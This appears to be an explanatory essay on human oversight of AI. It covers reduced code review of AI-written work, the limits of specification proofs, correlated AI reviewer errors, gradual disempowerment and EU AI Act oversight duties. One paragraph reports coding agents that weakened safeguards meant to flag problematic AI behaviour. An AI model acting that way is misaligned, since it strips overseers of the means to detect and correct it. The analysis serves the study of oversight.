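Public code suggests that people are already reading less where they automate most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this share held steady. The share for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, though this gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. People reviewed less than 30 percent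 of pull requests from contributors the paper calls "fleet operators," who apparently run many agents. This group's rate was only about 50 percent before such agents existed, so AI cannot explain all of the difference.

Machine-checked proof could make some of this reading unnecessary. A programmer writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the code must do, and a proof checker confirms that the code meets it in every case the specification covers. This is much stronger evidence than a tired colleague's approval, but it doesn't show that the specification is right. An agent might prove that a scheduling program never makes a van late for a pickup, but a program that schedules no pickups would also pass. So would one that keeps Ortiz aboard for ninety minutes, because the specification doesn't limit ride times. Such proofs could help oversight by giving reviewers more time to read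 specifications, if they know enough about the service to see what is missing.

### Differences from routing software

Unlike routing software, which only returns a plan, an AI model can also discuss one. A dispatcher could show it plan A and ask who does badly under it, and the model could point to Ortiz. It could also propose other objectives or argue against the agency's current one. With an AI tutor, the Finnish accountants could have practised on invented clients and asked about every step they did not understand, instead of working out the method from old files. AI could therefore reverse some of the skill loss it causes, but only if people use it to learn, and the accountants rarely opened even the explanations they had.

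AI is also harder to inspect. An agency that doubts its routing objective can read the formula or demand it from the supplier, but nobody can read the goals of a large AI model this way. Its developers reward some kinds of behaviour in training, which produces an enormous set of numbers, none of them labelled with a goal such as "minimize van hours." Companies' published statements of how their models should behave describe only what the developers hoped for. Although a French court could order La Poste to produce the basis for its standard times, there may be no such document for a model's learned goals, so developers have to infer them from tests of its behaviour and studies of its internal workings.

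An AI model's advice about objectives may also have the same faults as the system it is judging. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 percent of bad objectives. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9 percent get past both. If the second is a similar model that misses 80 percent of what the first misses, 24 percent get past both, and the organization may feel safer than it should. Re-optimizing with an unchanged objective produces similarly reassuring agreement. In the TASTE tests, the models fixated on the original question, which suggests that they may be weakest when someone needs to challenge the question itself.

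Unlike routing software, AI agents sometimes interfere with the people who supervise them. EconoTimes, citing an incident report OpenAI published in October 2026, reports that two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Whatever the cause, the theorem's remedy fails if the robot can disable the means of correcting it.

The people harmed by a bad objective may also be harder to hear from. Ortiz feels every minute of a long ride, and Dutch train crews could see from a sample roster that their days would be dull. When an AI agent helps design the next AI model, the people affected by its choices may be users who won't encounter that model for months. By the time they complain, other work may depend on those choices. Much of the best knowledge in the routing cases came from people who lived with the results, so this difference may matter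 more than any decline in researchers' skill.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Even if people notice a wrong goal, institutions may no longer have to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do the work, generate tax revenue through the companies that own it and produce much of the culture, institutions will have less need to keep people satisfied. Elections and consumer choice may continue but have less influence. Losing influence in one area can speed up its loss in another, for instance when companies that depend little on human workers use their wealth to shape the law. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, and each decision to automate may look reasonable by itself.

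The paper draws on older warnings. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2019 that machine learning would make society better at getting what it can measure, while harm to what it can't measure slowly mounted. Critch and Russell described institutions handing over control because automated rivals work and trade faster.

Knowing what is wrong with an objective does little good unless someone can press the organization to change it. The Netherlands Railways dispute shows this on a small scale. Managers rethought Church Circles after drivers and conductors stopped the trains. If the trains had run themselves, passengers might have had their own complaints about the plan, but nobody could have gone on strike. Gap's part-time staff had less power because the company could replace them more easily, and campaigners and state officials had to press retailers from outside.

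*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises one good objection to the larger argument. It points out that gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Yet in some of these scenarios, AI undermines the economic and political systems that its development depends on for electricity, chips and investment. A serious breakdown could stall that development, which might give people time to recover control, although the breakdown itself would cause hardship.

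Another objection is that people can keep influence without being economically necessary. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, own property and often get their way. Citizens could own shares in AI companies and use AI advisers to argue with officials. But pensioners live in societies that still depend on their children's labour. Oil-rich states that need little tax from their citizens may be a closer comparison, and some have treated them generously while giving them very little say.

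No society has yet automated enough to test the argument, and small cases like the Dutch strike make only part of it plausible. But better training for overseers would not remove the danger it describes.

### What European law requires of overseers

Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI in some regulated products and in listed uses such as hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. The category covers some software that manages workers, such as programs that assign tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. A program that only chooses the order of a van's stops would probably fall outside it, as would most research agents at an AI company.

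Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret that output correctly
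- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organization must also monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

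These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The Act is right to require authority as well as competence. Gap's store managers had plenty of competence, and La Poste's local managers had almost no authority over the standard times. But the Act says less about whether an overseer must be able to question what a system is for. It defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, and the organization must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. An overseer could learn to read the screens, recognize malfunctions and use the stop button without considering whether the system should pursue that purpose.

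Even if a version of the van software counted as high-risk, Plan A would not be an anomaly, because the program is working as its designers intended. The dispatcher could override the plan on Tuesday to spare Ortiz the long ride, and again on Wednesday. The two articles would not expressly require anyone to ask why the dispatcher kept making the same override, unless the long rides created a risk to Ortiz's health, safety or fundamental rights. Unequal treatment of disabled riders might create such a risk, but a bad use of everyone's time probably would not.

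Article 27 goes somewhat further. Before they first use certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some private organizations must describe whom the system is likely to affect and how it could harm those people's fundamental rights. This assessment could reveal what an objective omits, especially if the organization asks the people concerned. But the organization has to update the assessment only when it considers that something relevant has changed, so it will need people who can recognize such changes.
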